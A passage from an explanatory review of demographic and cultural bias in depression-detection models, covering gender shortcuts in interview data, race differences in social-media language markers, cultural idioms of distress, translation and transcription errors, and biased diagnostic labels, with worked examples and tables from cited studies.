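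Accuracy still varied between groups, and more by age than by gender. The largest gender gap, about 20 points, was in MentalBERT, which had extra training on Reddit posts. Perez-Toro and colleagues attribute the gap to Reddit's mostly male users. But many of their scores are exact multiples of 1/32, which suggests a test set of 32 recordings. If half were from women, a gap of 20 points amounts to about three recordings.

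### Gender as a shortcut

Uneven base rates create another route to error, and it can affect large groups too. In the combined training and validation sets of DAIC-WOZ, 24 of 63 women (38%) and 19 of 79 men (24%) count as depressed. Signs of gender therefore help to predict the label even if they have nothing to do with illness. Bayes' rule shows how this affects an individual:

odds of depression = odds for the person's gender × strength of the other evidence

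The odds of depression are the number of people with depression divided by the number without it, which gives 24 ÷ 39 = 0.62 for women and 19 ÷ 60 = 0.32 for men. Suppose a woman and a man make the same remarks, and for both genders these remarks are twice as common among people with depression as among people without it. The remarks double the odds, to 1.23 for her (a probability of 55%) and 0.63 for him (39%). With a 50% cut-off, the model flags the woman but misses the man.

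This is sensible statistics if the clinic's patients have the same base rates, although it lowers sensitivity for men. But the rates in DAIC-WOZ partly reflect who answered the advertisements. In its test set they are almost equal, at 7 of 24 women and 7 of 23 men, so the shortcut no longer helps. (Hu and colleagues write "7 out of 25" men in their text, but their table lists 23, which also fits the percentage they give.)

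Using gender alone would lower the average loss on the combined sets slightly, from 0.613 to 0.602. Doubling the probability for the three Hispanic participants would lower it by about as much, but the gain from gender is much easier to achieve because a speaker's voice carries clues to gender throughout the interview.

In *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024) found that 11 of the 20 acoustic features most closely related to depression in the training set also differed between women and men. The top five, four of which measured pitch, were all among the 20 features that best distinguished the genders. This overlap may be partly an artefact of the sample. Women make up 55% of the depressed participants but 36% of the others, so higher pitch would be associated with depression even if depression had no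 effect on pitch.

#### Removing the shortcut by balancing

*Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, by Bailey and Plumbley, tested whether an older audio model relied on this shortcut. The usual procedure for that model already balanced the labels by randomly discarding people without depression until 31 remained, equal to the number with depression, but this leaves the gender imbalance in place. On average, the reduced set has 17 depressed and 11 non-depressed women, and 14 depressed and 20 non-depressed men. A model using only gender would do best on this set by flagging every woman and no man as depressed.

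Bailey and Plumbley instead sampled 14 people from each combination of gender and label. The training set shrank only from 62 people to 56, so any change in performance should come mostly from its make-up. They measured F1, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged people who are depressed), and averaged it over the two labels. F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.539 in one version of the model and from 0.634 to 0.549 in another. They concluded that gender bias in the data can inflate reported performance.

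The validation set supports this reading, because women in it were also depressed more often than men. Labelling every woman as depressed and every man as not depressed would give an F1 of 0.51, not far below the balanced model's score. But the set had only 35 people, 12 of them depressed, so a few changed predictions could produce much of the drop. Scores for models given the raw sound wave changed far less, from a fall of 0.03 to a rise of 0.02, and every version of these models became better at recognising depressed men.

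#### Subtracting the effect of gender

Hu and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut without discarding anyone. Their system turns a recording into a list of numbers and adds one more for gender. A main network uses this list to calculate a score F for each possible answer, "depressed" and "not depressed". A second network calculates a score G for each answer from gender alone.

During training, the system adds the two scores. One part of the loss measures the error of this combination and another the error of the gender network by itself, so the second network learns whatever gender alone can predict. The system also learns a constant, c, which replaces F when there is no information about the person. It adjusts c so that predictions made without the recording have a distribution similar to those made with it. At test time it calculates, for each answer:

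corrected score = ln σ(G + F) − ln σ(G + c)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The second term represents the counterfactual case in which the system receives only the person's gender.

For example, suppose a woman's G scores are 0.5 for "depressed" and −0.5 for "not depressed", her F scores are −0.2 and 0.2, and c is 0. The combined scores are 0.3 and −0.3, so the uncorrected answer is "depressed". The corrected scores are −0.08 and 0.12, so the corrected answer is "not depressed". The method cannot guarantee that gender no longer affects the answer, because the main network also receives gender as an input and can detect it from the voice.

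Hu and colleagues applied the correction to two audio models, STA and NetVLAD. Their accuracy, F1 and fairness figures imply these counts on the 47 test participants:

| | STA, before | STA, after | NetVLAD, before | NetVLAD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed women found, of 7 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Depressed men found, of 7 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Women wrongly flagged, of 17 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Men wrongly flagged, of 16 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

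As expected from the shortcut, the uncorrected models found more of the depressed women than of the depressed men and raised more false alarms about women. The correction narrowed the difference in sensitivity from 43 to 14 percentage points for STA and from 29 to 14 for NetVLAD, but both models were now more sensitive for men. Hu and colleagues also report higher overall accuracy, though each model classified only one more person correctly. STA found seven of the 14 depressed people both before and after the correction, but afterward it missed fewer men and more women.

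These experiments all used audio. In a transcript, the clues to gender are subtler, such as a mention of a husband or a pregnancy, so the shortcut may be weaker in a language model.

### Race and gender on Twitter

The most detailed experiment on text used Twitter posts and logistic regression, a much simpler method than a language model. In *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze analysed two datasets, each with equal numbers of users who had announced a depression diagnosis and comparison users. CLPsych had 950 people, and Multitask, which partly overlaps with it, had 2,800.

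White users and women were overrepresented in both. The training part of CLPsych included no Hispanic men at all. The other minority groups were so small that the researchers combined Asian, Black and Hispanic users into one category, people of colour. They then trained the classifier on 100 random resamples of each dataset and averaged the F1 scores:

| | CLPsych | Multitask, as collected | Multitask, matched to US depression rates | Multitask, equal groups |
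|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The classifier did worst for women of colour in one dataset, but in the other it did best for them and worst for men of colour. This reversal suggests that the gaps come more from the particular people in each sample than from a fixed difference in how hard a group is to assess. F1 also depends on the base rate, so some of the gaps may reflect the mix of labels in each group. A classifier that flags everybody has an F1 of 0.67 in a group where half the people are depressed and 0.33 where a fifth are.

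To test whether group size alone explained the gaps, Aguirre and colleagues trained classifiers on equal numbers of people from each group and gradually enlarged the sample. The classifiers still made more errors for people of colour when group sizes were equal. After the researchers had used everyone in a small group, adding people from other groups continued to improve its results, so at least some signs of depression carry over between groups.

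Making the groups equal in Multitask cut the gap between white men and men of colour from 0.38 to 0.20. Men of colour gained only 0.03, while the other groups lost 0.09 to 0.15. Matching the groups to national depression rates worked better, reducing the gap to 0.18, with men of colour gaining 0.11. Both methods discarded data, a likely reason for the other groups' losses.

Differences in language may explain part of the remaining gap. Earlier research had linked depression to more frequent use of words such as "I" and "my". In CLPsych, this marker did not distinguish depressed people of colour from the comparison users, and in Multitask it did not do so for men of colour. The marker's failure cannot fully explain the gap, because the CLPsych classifier still scored 0.76 for men of colour.

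Aguirre and colleagues inferred users' race and gender from the words in their posts, since nobody in these datasets had stated either for the study. The classifiers were about 82% accurate for race and 83% for gender, and the researchers kept only users for whom the classifier was at least 95% confident. This filter probably selected people of colour whose language differed most from that of white users, which would exaggerate the gaps. Two other ways of assigning the groups gave smaller gaps, although people of colour still tended to fare worse. When the researchers inferred race and gender from names, Black users and men were overrepresented instead of underrepresented, but Hispanic users were still underrepresented.

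There is little comparable evidence from fine-tuned language models. The closest is the study by Junias and colleagues, which had three depressed Hispanic participants and doubtful labels. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) compares the accuracy of general models such as GPT-4.1 Mini by sex, age and race, and finds smaller and less consistent sex differences for anxiety and PTSD than for depression. These results can help people choose a general model, but they cannot show how a small training set affects a subgroup.

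### Which errors more data would remove

Rolf and colleagues model a group's error as the sum of three parts:

group's error ≈ a ÷ n_g^p + b ÷ n^q + δ

The first part shrinks as the number of people in the group, n_g, grows. The second shrinks as the whole dataset, n, grows, because what the model learns from one group's data can help with another. The last, δ, does not shrink, however many people take part. The constants a, b, p and q differ between tasks, and the formula applies only above some minimum group size, so a group of three may be too small.

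Suppose a group makes up 9 of the 144 people in a dataset, with a = 0.6, b = 1.2, δ = 0.1 and both exponents equal to ½. Its error is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 40%. Recruiting 27 more people from the group would reduce this to 29%. Recruiting 432 people from other groups would reduce it only to 35%, and no amount of recruitment could bring it below 10%.

Adding more people from the group would mainly reduce variance, including the memorisation of a few individuals. Chen and colleagues divide the remaining error into noise, which arises when the input lacks the information needed to predict the label, and a poor fit between the type of model and the data. Better information, such as longer interviews with people who answer briefly, can reduce the noise, and a more flexible model can improve the fit.

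More data can even strengthen the gender shortcut. If researchers recruited another thousand volunteers for DAIC-WOZ in the same way, the base rates would probably stay near 38% and 24%, and the model would learn the difference more precisely. To avoid this, they would have to change the mix of people or the training method. More data also would not remove label bias, which Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude from their analysis.

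Researchers can estimate how much recruiting more patients would help by training on increasingly large subsets of their data and plotting the error for each group separately. The MADRS-BERT curves that levelled off were for all patients combined. A separate curve for patients aged 50 or over could still be falling, though it would be very rough with only ten such patients.

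## Differences in how people describe their symptoms

Recruiting more people from a small group works well if its members describe depression much as everyone else does, because the model then only needs enough examples to distinguish real signs of illness from coincidences. It helps less if the same words are strong evidence of depression in one group and weak evidence in another, because a model can then be wrong about a group of any size.

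The quantity that matters is the probability of depression given the text. A group can be rare while this probability is the same for its members as for anyone else who says the same thing. A group can also be large while the probability differs:

P(depressed | text, group A) ≠ P(depressed | text, group B)

### One phrase in two groups

Suppose that two groups have 200 people each, 50 of them depressed. In group A, people say "my body is heavy" mostly when they feel low. In group B, many people do physical work and say it after a long shift. The numbers are invented:

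| | Group A | Group B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed people who say it | 32 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 40 of 100 |
| Other people who say it | 8 of 150 | 32 of 150 | 40 of 300 |
| Probability of depression, given the phrase | 32 ÷ 40 = 80% | 8 ÷ 40 = 20% | 40 ÷ 80 = 50% |

A model that learns a single rule for both groups gives everyone who uses the phrase a 50% probability of depression, which is too low for group A and too high for group B. In group B, the phrase is weak evidence against depression, because 20% of the people who use it have depression, compared with a base rate of 25%. If the model flags everyone who uses the phrase, its sensitivity is 64% and its false positive rate is 5% in group A, compared with 16% and 21% in group B.

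The groups here have equal starting odds, unlike those behind the gender shortcut in DAIC-WOZ. The problem arises because the same remark is stronger evidence when it comes from one group than from another.

Recruiting more people does not solve the problem on its own. If group B had only 20 people, in the same proportions, the pooled probability would be about 75%, which is nearly right for group A and far too high for group B. Recruiting the other 180 would lower it to 50%, making it more accurate for group B but less accurate for group A. To be accurate for both groups, the model needs information that distinguishes the two uses of the phrase. Group membership would be enough in this example, but context is usually better, because some people in group B also use the phrase when they are low. A language model can learn that "my body is heavy" is weaker evidence of low mood when the speaker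 has just mentioned a double shift, if the training data contain enough such cases.

### Bodily symptoms and idioms of distress

Psychiatrists call bodily complaints such as headache or fatigue somatic symptoms, and they call it somatisation when people express distress mainly through them. An idiom of distress is a community's shared way of expressing suffering, whether or not it matches a diagnosis. These idioms can be everyday expressions. *Psychologist in a Pocket* (2016), which describes a word list for depression screening, notes that people's own expressions can differ from the wording of tests and diagnostic manuals.

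The best-known example comes from China, where neurasthenia was a common diagnosis in the 1980s for people with fatigue, poor sleep and pain. Dere, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond “somatization” and “psychologization”*, describe how Arthur Kleinman examined 100 patients with this diagnosis and found that 87 also met American criteria for some form of depression. Of the 100 patients, 90% had headaches and 78% had insomnia, but only 9% reported depressed mood. A model trained to detect depression from expressions of sadness would have missed most of the patients with depression.

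Dere and colleagues tested, symptom by symptom, the generalization that Asian patients talk about their bodies and Western patients about their feelings. They studied 175 psychiatric outpatients in Changsha and 107 outpatients of European descent in Toronto. Interviewers first asked each patient an open question about why they had come and recorded the first four problems they mentioned. They then went through a fixed list of symptoms.

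| | Changsha | Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered depressed mood | 56% | 49% |
| Volunteered hopelessness | 1% | 8% |
| Volunteered fatigue | 21% | 28% |
| Volunteered pain | 10% | 9% |
| Reported weight gain when asked | 2% | 16% |
| Reported oversleeping when asked | 6% | 18% |

On the fixed list, the Chinese patients reported more of the typical somatic symptoms overall and fewer psychological ones. But they were at least as likely as the Canadians to volunteer depressed mood, and the Canadians reported more of some bodily symptoms, such as weight gain. The comparison doesn't isolate culture, because family doctors had referred most of the Toronto patients to a depression clinic, while most of the Changsha patients had come on their own to a clinic for a wider range of problems.

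The symptoms people report also depend on the setting. In an earlier analysis of the same patients, which Dere and colleagues summarise, the Chinese patients clearly put more weight on somatic symptoms only in a structured interview with an unfamiliar clinician; on a questionnaire, the two groups reported them equally. A study of 1,146 depressed patients in 14 countries likewise found that people were more likely to present somatic symptoms at walk-in centres than to a doctor they knew.

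Differences in how people describe symptoms are a problem for interview datasets, where the text often comes from a conversation with a stranger or an animated character, while the label comes from a questionnaire. Someone may talk about headaches in the interview but report low mood on the questionnaire. The label can be right, but the model has learned to predict it from different words used by other participants.

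Dere and colleagues also point out that the term "Chinese somatisation" implies that the Western pattern is the norm, and that researchers could equally study why Western patients emphasise psychological symptoms so much. *Depression among Asian Americans* (2011) attributes the distinction between physical and psychological symptoms to a Western habit of treating mind and body as separate, although the standard diagnosis of depression relies on both kinds of symptom.

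Differences among people grouped under one culture can also contradict the stereotype. Yik and Chen (2023), in *Unraveling Chinese talk about emotion*, asked 152 students in Hong Kong to list words describing a recent illness. Emotion words made up 49% of the answers from mainland Chinese students and 38% of those from Hong Kong students, and the two groups did not differ significantly in their use of purely somatic words. Yik and Chen had expected the mainland students, who identified more strongly with Chinese culture, to use more somatic words and fewer emotional ones. The students answered anonymously about any illness, so the result is weak evidence of how depressed patients talk to a psychiatrist, but it does show that a label like "Chinese" is a poor predictor of what somebody will say.

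Clinicians can avoid guessing from a patient's background by using the Cultural Formulation Interview, a set of 16 questions in DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual. The questions include how patients would describe the problem to family or friends, what they think caused it and where they have looked for help. The answers would give a model the context that "my body is heavy" lacks. If an interview contains only standard symptom questions, neither the annotator nor the model can recover that context later.

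### Black and White users on Facebook

The most direct test of whether the same words differ as evidence of depression between groups is *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024). It studied 868 American Facebook users who had filled in the PHQ-9, which adds a question about suicidal thoughts to the PHQ-8. Half were Black and half White, and 76% were women. Rai and colleagues selected them from 2,179 volunteers so that the two groups had similar ages and the same mix of genders. The groups had also written similar amounts, with a median of about 12,600 words for Black participants and 14,300 for White participants. Because neither group was rare in this dataset, rarity cannot explain the results.

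White participants with more severe depression used words such as "I" and "my" more often, but Black participants showed no such relationship. Aguirre and colleagues had found much the same for people of colour on Twitter. Black participants also used these words more often overall. A single rule for both groups that treats frequent use of "I" as a sign of depression would therefore tend to overrate depression in Black users and do a poor job of distinguishing those who are more depressed from those who are less so.

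Rai and colleagues then looked at 23 topics, or clusters of related words, that expressed negative emotion and were linked to depression in the sample as a whole. Five of them, including self-criticism, worthlessness and not belonging, were linked to depression only among White participants.

Finally, they trained models on one group's posts to predict PHQ-9 scores, then tested them on both groups. One version used counts of words, phrases and topics, and the other used BERT's representations of the text, without fine-tuning BERT. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

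| Training data | White test participants | Black test participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants, word and topic counts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants, word and topic counts | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| White participants, BERT | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Black participants, BERT | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Even the strongest of these correlations is modest. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in scores, and one of 0.13 for less than 2%.

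The second row is the surprising one because the model trained on Black participants' posts did no better than the model trained on White participants' posts. If Black participants had simply expressed depression in different words, as in the invented example, a model trained on their posts should have learned those words and done better. Their posts may have contained little evidence of depression of any kind, or the evidence may have been there but 434 people were too few to train a model on thousands of words and topics.

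#### The dispute over public posts

Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features the study did not examine, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects to the first suggestion because Facebook posts are public and many people hide their feelings there for fear of being judged. Black users may have more reason to do so because their depression can be linked to experiences of racism. The signs might appear in private conversations, text messages or therapy, which also provide more context than a post of about ten words. De Freitas adds that newer language models may interpret Black people's writing better than BERT does, and that Black Americans differ greatly from one another.

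Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, argues that fine-tuning BERT would probably have worked better than using it unchanged. Wang also argues that neither of the suggested explanations accounts for why models trained on Black participants did better on White participants, when models usually do best on people like those in their training data.

Wang's second point is weaker than it looks. With 434 people in each test group, a correlation has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 either way, so chance could easily produce the difference between 0.20 and 0.13, but not plausibly the one between 0.39 and 0.13. The point about fine-tuning is fair, and it leaves open how a fine-tuned model would have done.

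The original study does not seem far from De Freitas's position on the main question, since it lists its reliance on Facebook as a weakness and calls for research on spoken language. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, coauthor Sharath Guntuku said the team did not know the exact reason for the result and mentioned differences in self-disclosure and in how people use social media. Coauthor Sunny Rai, quoted by Penn Medicine, the university's health system, named perceived stigma and a possible need for more data.

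Rai and colleagues found no significant difference by race for 18 of the 23 topics, which also counts against the idea that depression leaves no trace in Black people's language, though a sample of this size could miss small differences. Junias and colleagues' experiment offers some further, though weak, support for De Freitas, because GPT-4o-mini did better on interviews with African American participants than on those with White participants. A much better test would collect public posts and a private interview from the same people and compare how well each predicts their scores.

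The topic people write about could also explain part of the gap. Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, randomly assigned 457 American students to write for three minutes about either their saddest or their happiest experience. Students with more depressive symptoms used "I" more often in the sad stories (a correlation of 0.15) but not in the happy ones (−0.05). If one group posts mostly good news on Facebook, this marker may fail for that group even though it would work in a conversation about a bad week. Asking everyone the same interview questions reduces this problem.

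Some signals may carry over between groups better than others. In *This and that in depression* (2025), participants chose "this" or "that", or the equivalent in their own language, to go with each word in a series. A single model could classify self-reported depression from these choices across seven languages. The number of participants varied widely by language, so the result is less certain for languages with fewer participants. The task also fixes what people respond to, unlike ordinary speech.

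### What language models already associate with depression

The base model's own associations matter more for groups with few examples in the fine-tuning data. Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, tested whether these vary by culture. They told general language models to answer as a person with depression from the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, China or India, and to choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14. Five of the symptoms were somatic. The team ran each prompt 100 times and calculated:

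cultural difference = share of somatic choices for the Eastern personas − share for the Western personas

A positive difference would match the usual clinical finding. With English prompts, only 3 of 30 combinations of model, prompt wording and number of choices clearly showed one. When Sakai and colleagues wrote the prompts for the Eastern personas in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi, the difference moved in the expected direction in 15 of the 30 combinations, which is no better than chance. One model, a version of DeepSeek, did improve consistently.

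The models mostly picked the same symptoms regardless of the persona. Tiredness and depressed mood came up about 60% of the times they could have. Suicidal thoughts almost never came up, perhaps because developers train models to avoid the subject.

The standard used to score the models in this experiment is questionable. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that the East–West contrast is a simplification, and their symptom list combines weight loss with weight gain and insomnia with oversleeping. Dere and colleagues found weight gain and oversleeping more often in Toronto than in Changsha, so a model that chose "weight or appetite change" for a Canadian could be right and still score lower. The experiment is stronger evidence that the personas had little effect than that the models were wrong about patients.

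Sakai and colleagues suggest that chatbots could emphasise somatic symptoms for users from Eastern countries. Basing this on nationality seems risky, because more than half of the patients in Changsha volunteered depressed mood. Asking everyone about both somatic and psychological symptoms would be safer.

#### The same message in English and Chinese

The language of a text can change a model's rating even when the content stays the same. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message from a friend who found it hard to concentrate and had no energy. The message and instructions were in either English or Chinese, and the prompt set the scene in either China or the United States. They collected 100 responses for each combination of model, language and setting, 800 in all. In each response, the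 model rated from 0 to 100 how depressed the friend was and how strongly it would recommend a therapist.

| Average rating | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, depression | 68.2 | 66.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o, recommending a therapist | 81.2 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, depression | 62.9 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, recommending a therapist | 70.0 | 46.1 |

Both models gave higher ratings in English, but the effect on ChatGPT's depression rating was tiny. DeepSeek gave exactly 40 in all 200 Chinese trials, which looks more like a fixed default than an assessment of the friend. The country in the prompt had no consistent effect. ChatGPT rated the friend slightly more depressed in the Chinese setting, while DeepSeek gave a slightly higher rating in the American setting when prompted in English.

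The 800 responses all concern one short message, so the small statistical errors show how consistently the models rate that message, not patients in general. There is also no correct rating to compare them with, so the Chinese ratings may be too low, the English ones may be too high, or two sentences may not be enough to rate anyone.

#### Dialect and anger

Differences within a language can matter as much. African American Vernacular English (AAVE) is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, which many but not all African Americans speak. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion detection on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, half of them with many features of AAVE. Only annotators who spoke AAVE decided which emotions were present in that half.

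SpanEmo, a popular model based on BERT, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the anger-free tweets in general American English and 60% of those in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Stricter labelling by the annotators who spoke AAVE is unlikely to explain the gap, since they generally marked more emotion than the other annotators did. The models' ratings depended more on profanity than the AAVE speakers' ratings did, although profanity in AAVE can be used for emphasis or in friendly talk.

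This is a real case of the problem in the invented example, with a swear word in place of "my body is heavy". The tweets date from 2010 to 2014 and the task was to detect emotion, not depression, so the size of the error won't transfer directly to depression models. But one built on a similar base could mistake ordinary speech for irritability or hostility.

### What translation and transcription remove

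Researchers sometimes translate text into English because the best base model, or the only suitable one, works in English. Jia and colleagues' results suggest that this can shift a model's ratings even if the translation is good. Translation can also remove information. The Chinese word *nanshou*, for instance, can mean physical or emotional suffering depending on the context. An English translator has to choose between something like "ill" and "miserable", which determines whether the model receives a bodily complaint or a symptom of depression. Such words are common. Yik and Chen classed 14% of the mainland students' answers and 19% of the Hong Kong students' as words that can describe either state.

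The opposite problem arises when translation merges two expressions. Suppose that 20 people use an expression that usually refers to despair, and 14 of them are depressed. Another 20 use one that usually refers to a cold, and 4 are depressed. If the translator renders both as "I feel unwell", the data contain 40 people with the same complaint, 18 of them depressed. From those words alone, even a fine-tuned model can do no better than assign everyone a probability of 45%, whereas the original wording would have allowed it to assign 70% to the first group and 20% to the second.

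Translation can also add evidence that was not in the original text. *Depression across cultures and linguistic identities* (2024), an editorial, describes a study in Romania in which patients with major depression used the first person plural more often than the first person singular. Romanian speakers often leave out the pronoun because the verb ending shows the subject. An English translation has to supply it, so a count of "I" in the translated text partly reflects English grammar.

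Something similar can happen within one language. MADRS-BERT's eligibility rules allowed speakers of Swiss German, which has no standard spelling. If some patients answered in dialect, any transcript in standard German would be a partial translation.

Automatic transcription makes more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. Dorn and colleagues cite research showing that Zoom's automatic captions are significantly worse for AAVE. Suppose that 60% of depressed people in each of two groups use a phrase that indicates depression, and that the software transcribes it correctly 95% of the time for one group and 75% for the other. The phrase will then appear in 57% and 45% of the transcripts given to a model, a difference of 12 percentage points, even though both groups used it equally often.

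Tidying up a transcript can remove meaning even when the software recognizes every word. In AAVE, "I be tired" means that the speaker is habitually tired. If the software or a typist changes it to "I'm tired", the model's input no longer indicates how often the speaker is tired, which is what the PHQ-8 measures.

Speech recognition software can also make errors with disordered speech. It weighs the sounds it detects against which word sequences are likely, so it can replace a strange but accurate phrase with a common one, even though the strange phrase may be a symptom in a patient with psychosis. Many systems also leave out repetitions, fillers and long pauses. Slow, halting speech can be a sign of severe depression, though it is probably weaker evidence in an 80-year-old than in a 30-year-old. A model that receives only the cleaned-up words can't learn this link or how it varies with age.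 Transcription may also have contributed to the age differences that Perez-Toro and colleagues found.

Researchers can check for unequal errors by correcting a sample of transcripts by hand and calculating the word error rate for each group:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

An overall word error rate doesn't show differences between groups. A rate of 10% could combine 8% for the majority with 28% for a group that supplied a tenth of the words. The rate also counts every word equally, so turning "I can't sleep" into "I can sleep" counts as only one error.

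## What a diagnostic label assumes

Label errors change the answers a model learns to give, and they are harder to find than transcription errors in the text it receives because there is no recording to check a diagnosis against.

### Four kinds of label

Researchers decide who counts as ill in four main ways. Each relies on different assumptions about who seeks help and who speaks openly.

| Label | Who counts as ill | What it takes for granted |
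|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire cut-off | Anyone whose total reaches a set score | People notice their symptoms, report them honestly and understand the questions in the same way |
| Structured interview | Anyone who meets the diagnostic criteria in the interviewer's judgement | People talk openly to the interviewer, who weighs the same answer equally for everyone |
| Diagnosis in a health record | Anyone with a recorded diagnosis | Ill people reach a clinician, who recognises and records the illness equally well in every group |
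| Self-declared diagnosis online | Anyone who posts that they received a diagnosis | Ill people get a diagnosis, announce it in public and tell the truth |

Of the 201 studies that Bleuze and colleagues reviewed, 30 used a version of the PHQ and 17 reported labels from trained clinicians, while 137 used their own methods or did not say how they labelled people.

A cut-off is a compromise between missed cases and false alarms, and it depends on the people researchers used to set it. *Psychometric evaluation of the Malay version of the Montgomery-Asberg Depression Rating Scale* (Yee, Mat Yassim and colleagues, 2015) compared 50 outpatients diagnosed with depression by a psychiatrist with 100 medical workers. On this self-rated version, which runs from 0 to 27, a cut-off of 4 worked best, with a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 86%. In a community where 100 of 1,000 people are depressed,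 the same rates would produce 78 correct depression labels and 126 false ones, so only 38% of the people labelled as depressed would have depression.

The patients were also older than the workers (47 years on average, compared with 29), and fewer of them were Malay (30%, compared with 70%). Yee and colleagues adjusted for such differences when they compared average scores, but the cut-off comes from unadjusted scores.

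In a structured interview, a trained interviewer asks fixed questions tied to the criteria for each diagnosis. The interviewer is less likely to forget to ask about a symptom, but still has to judge whether, say, a patient's low mood was significant. A diagnosis in a health record may have been made without any fixed questions.

Self-declared diagnoses add another filter. For the two Twitter datasets in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, software searched for phrases such as "I have been diagnosed with", and a team of clinicians and computer scientists removed statements that did not look genuine. Nobody checked whether the users had received a diagnosis. The comparison users could have depression too. About 8% of American adults have major depression at any given time, so if the 475 comparison users in the smaller dataset had it at the same rate, around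 38 of them were depressed but labeled as not depressed.

This problem is more worrying in the Reddit data for eRisk, a yearly competition in detecting illness early from posts. Bleuze and colleagues report that a user who wrote "I was diagnosed with depression" counted as depressed, but one who wrote "I think I have depression" did not. The 755 comparison users included some who posted in a depression forum without mentioning a diagnosis. Someone who is ill, cannot afford a doctor and asks strangers for help may therefore be counted as healthy.

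The effects of needing a diagnosis and needing to announce it multiply, as the filters in recruitment do. If 60% of depressed people in one group have a diagnosis and 20% of those announce it, the label covers 12% of depressed people in that group. If the figures in another group are 40% and 10%, it covers 4%.

### A yes or no for a matter of degree

Bleuze and colleagues found yes-or-no labels in 146 of the 201 studies. With a PHQ-8 cut-off of 10, a person who scores 10 gets the same label as someone who scores 24 and the opposite label from someone who scores 9. Fine-tuning therefore penalizes the model equally for giving the same low probability of depression to the person with 10 points or the person with 24.

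Conditions also overlap. Low motivation and loss of pleasure are common in both depression and schizophrenia, so a depression questionnaire can flag people whose main illness is schizophrenia. Some people with depression or bipolar disorder have hallucinations or delusions. To distinguish their illness from schizophrenia, clinicians have to judge how long these psychotic symptoms lasted compared with the mood symptoms, and whether the psychotic symptoms ever occurred alone. A third diagnosis, schizoaffective disorder, covers people with prominent symptoms of both kinds. A dataset that labels each person only as "schizophrenia" or "not schizophrenia" doesn't show how close many of these decisions were.

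### When labels miss more people in one group

A label has its own sensitivity and specificity, just as a model does, and these can differ between groups. The share of a group that gets the label is:

share labelled ill = base rate × label sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − label specificity)

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 200 are ill. The label's specificity is 0.95 in both groups, but its sensitivity is 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B.

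| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and labelled ill | 180 | 120 |
| Ill but labelled well | 20 | 80 |
| Well but labelled ill | 40 | 40 |
| Well and labelled well | 760 | 760 |

A model can appear fair when measured against biased labels even when it is not. One that copies these labels perfectly scores 100% in both groups and satisfies equalized odds, but it misses 20 ill people in group A and 80 in group B, so its true sensitivity is 90% in group A and 60% in group B.

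Label errors can also make a perfectly accurate model look unfair. If a model identified every ill person and nobody else, its sensitivity measured against the labels would be 82% in group A (180 of 220) and 75% in group B (120 of 160), and its false positive rates would be 2.6% and 9.5%. Researchers who chose between the two models by these scores would pick the one that misses 100 ill people.

#### Whether a model copies the errors

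A model can copy label errors only if something in the text predicts them. Suppose the transcripts show clearly who is ill but not which ill people the annotators missed. If the model can tell the groups apart, it learns that people who sound ill have the label 90% of the time in group A and 60% of the time in group B. With a 50% cut-off, it flags every ill person in both groups and is more accurate than the labels it was trained on. With a 70% cut-off, which a clinic with few appointments might prefer, it flags every ill person in group A and nobody in group B.

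Health records are riskier because the clinician who makes the diagnosis often writes the notes too. In *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2026) analysed the first emergency psychiatric notes of 29,005 patients at a large medical centre. They used Mistral 7B, an openly available language model, to judge how each sentence would feel to the patient it described. Patients whose notes had a larger share of negative sentences were more likely to have a diagnosis of schizophrenia or a related psychotic disorder. Adjusting for this share weakened the association between race and diagnosis.

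Valentine and colleagues interpret the share of negative sentences as a measure of exposure to clinicians' bias. It probably measures severity too, since an accurate description of poor self-care is also negative. But if a clinician's attitude affects both the note and the diagnosis, a model trained on both can learn to reproduce that attitude.

#### Diagnoses around childbirth

In *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders*, Hall, Montoya and colleagues (2026) estimate how unequal labels from records can be. They linked a survey of new mothers in Michigan to claims from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Among women who reported symptoms of depression, 44.5% of white women and 27.2% of Black women had a diagnosis of a mood or anxiety disorder in their claims. The sample had 1,216 women, weighted to represent about 60,000.

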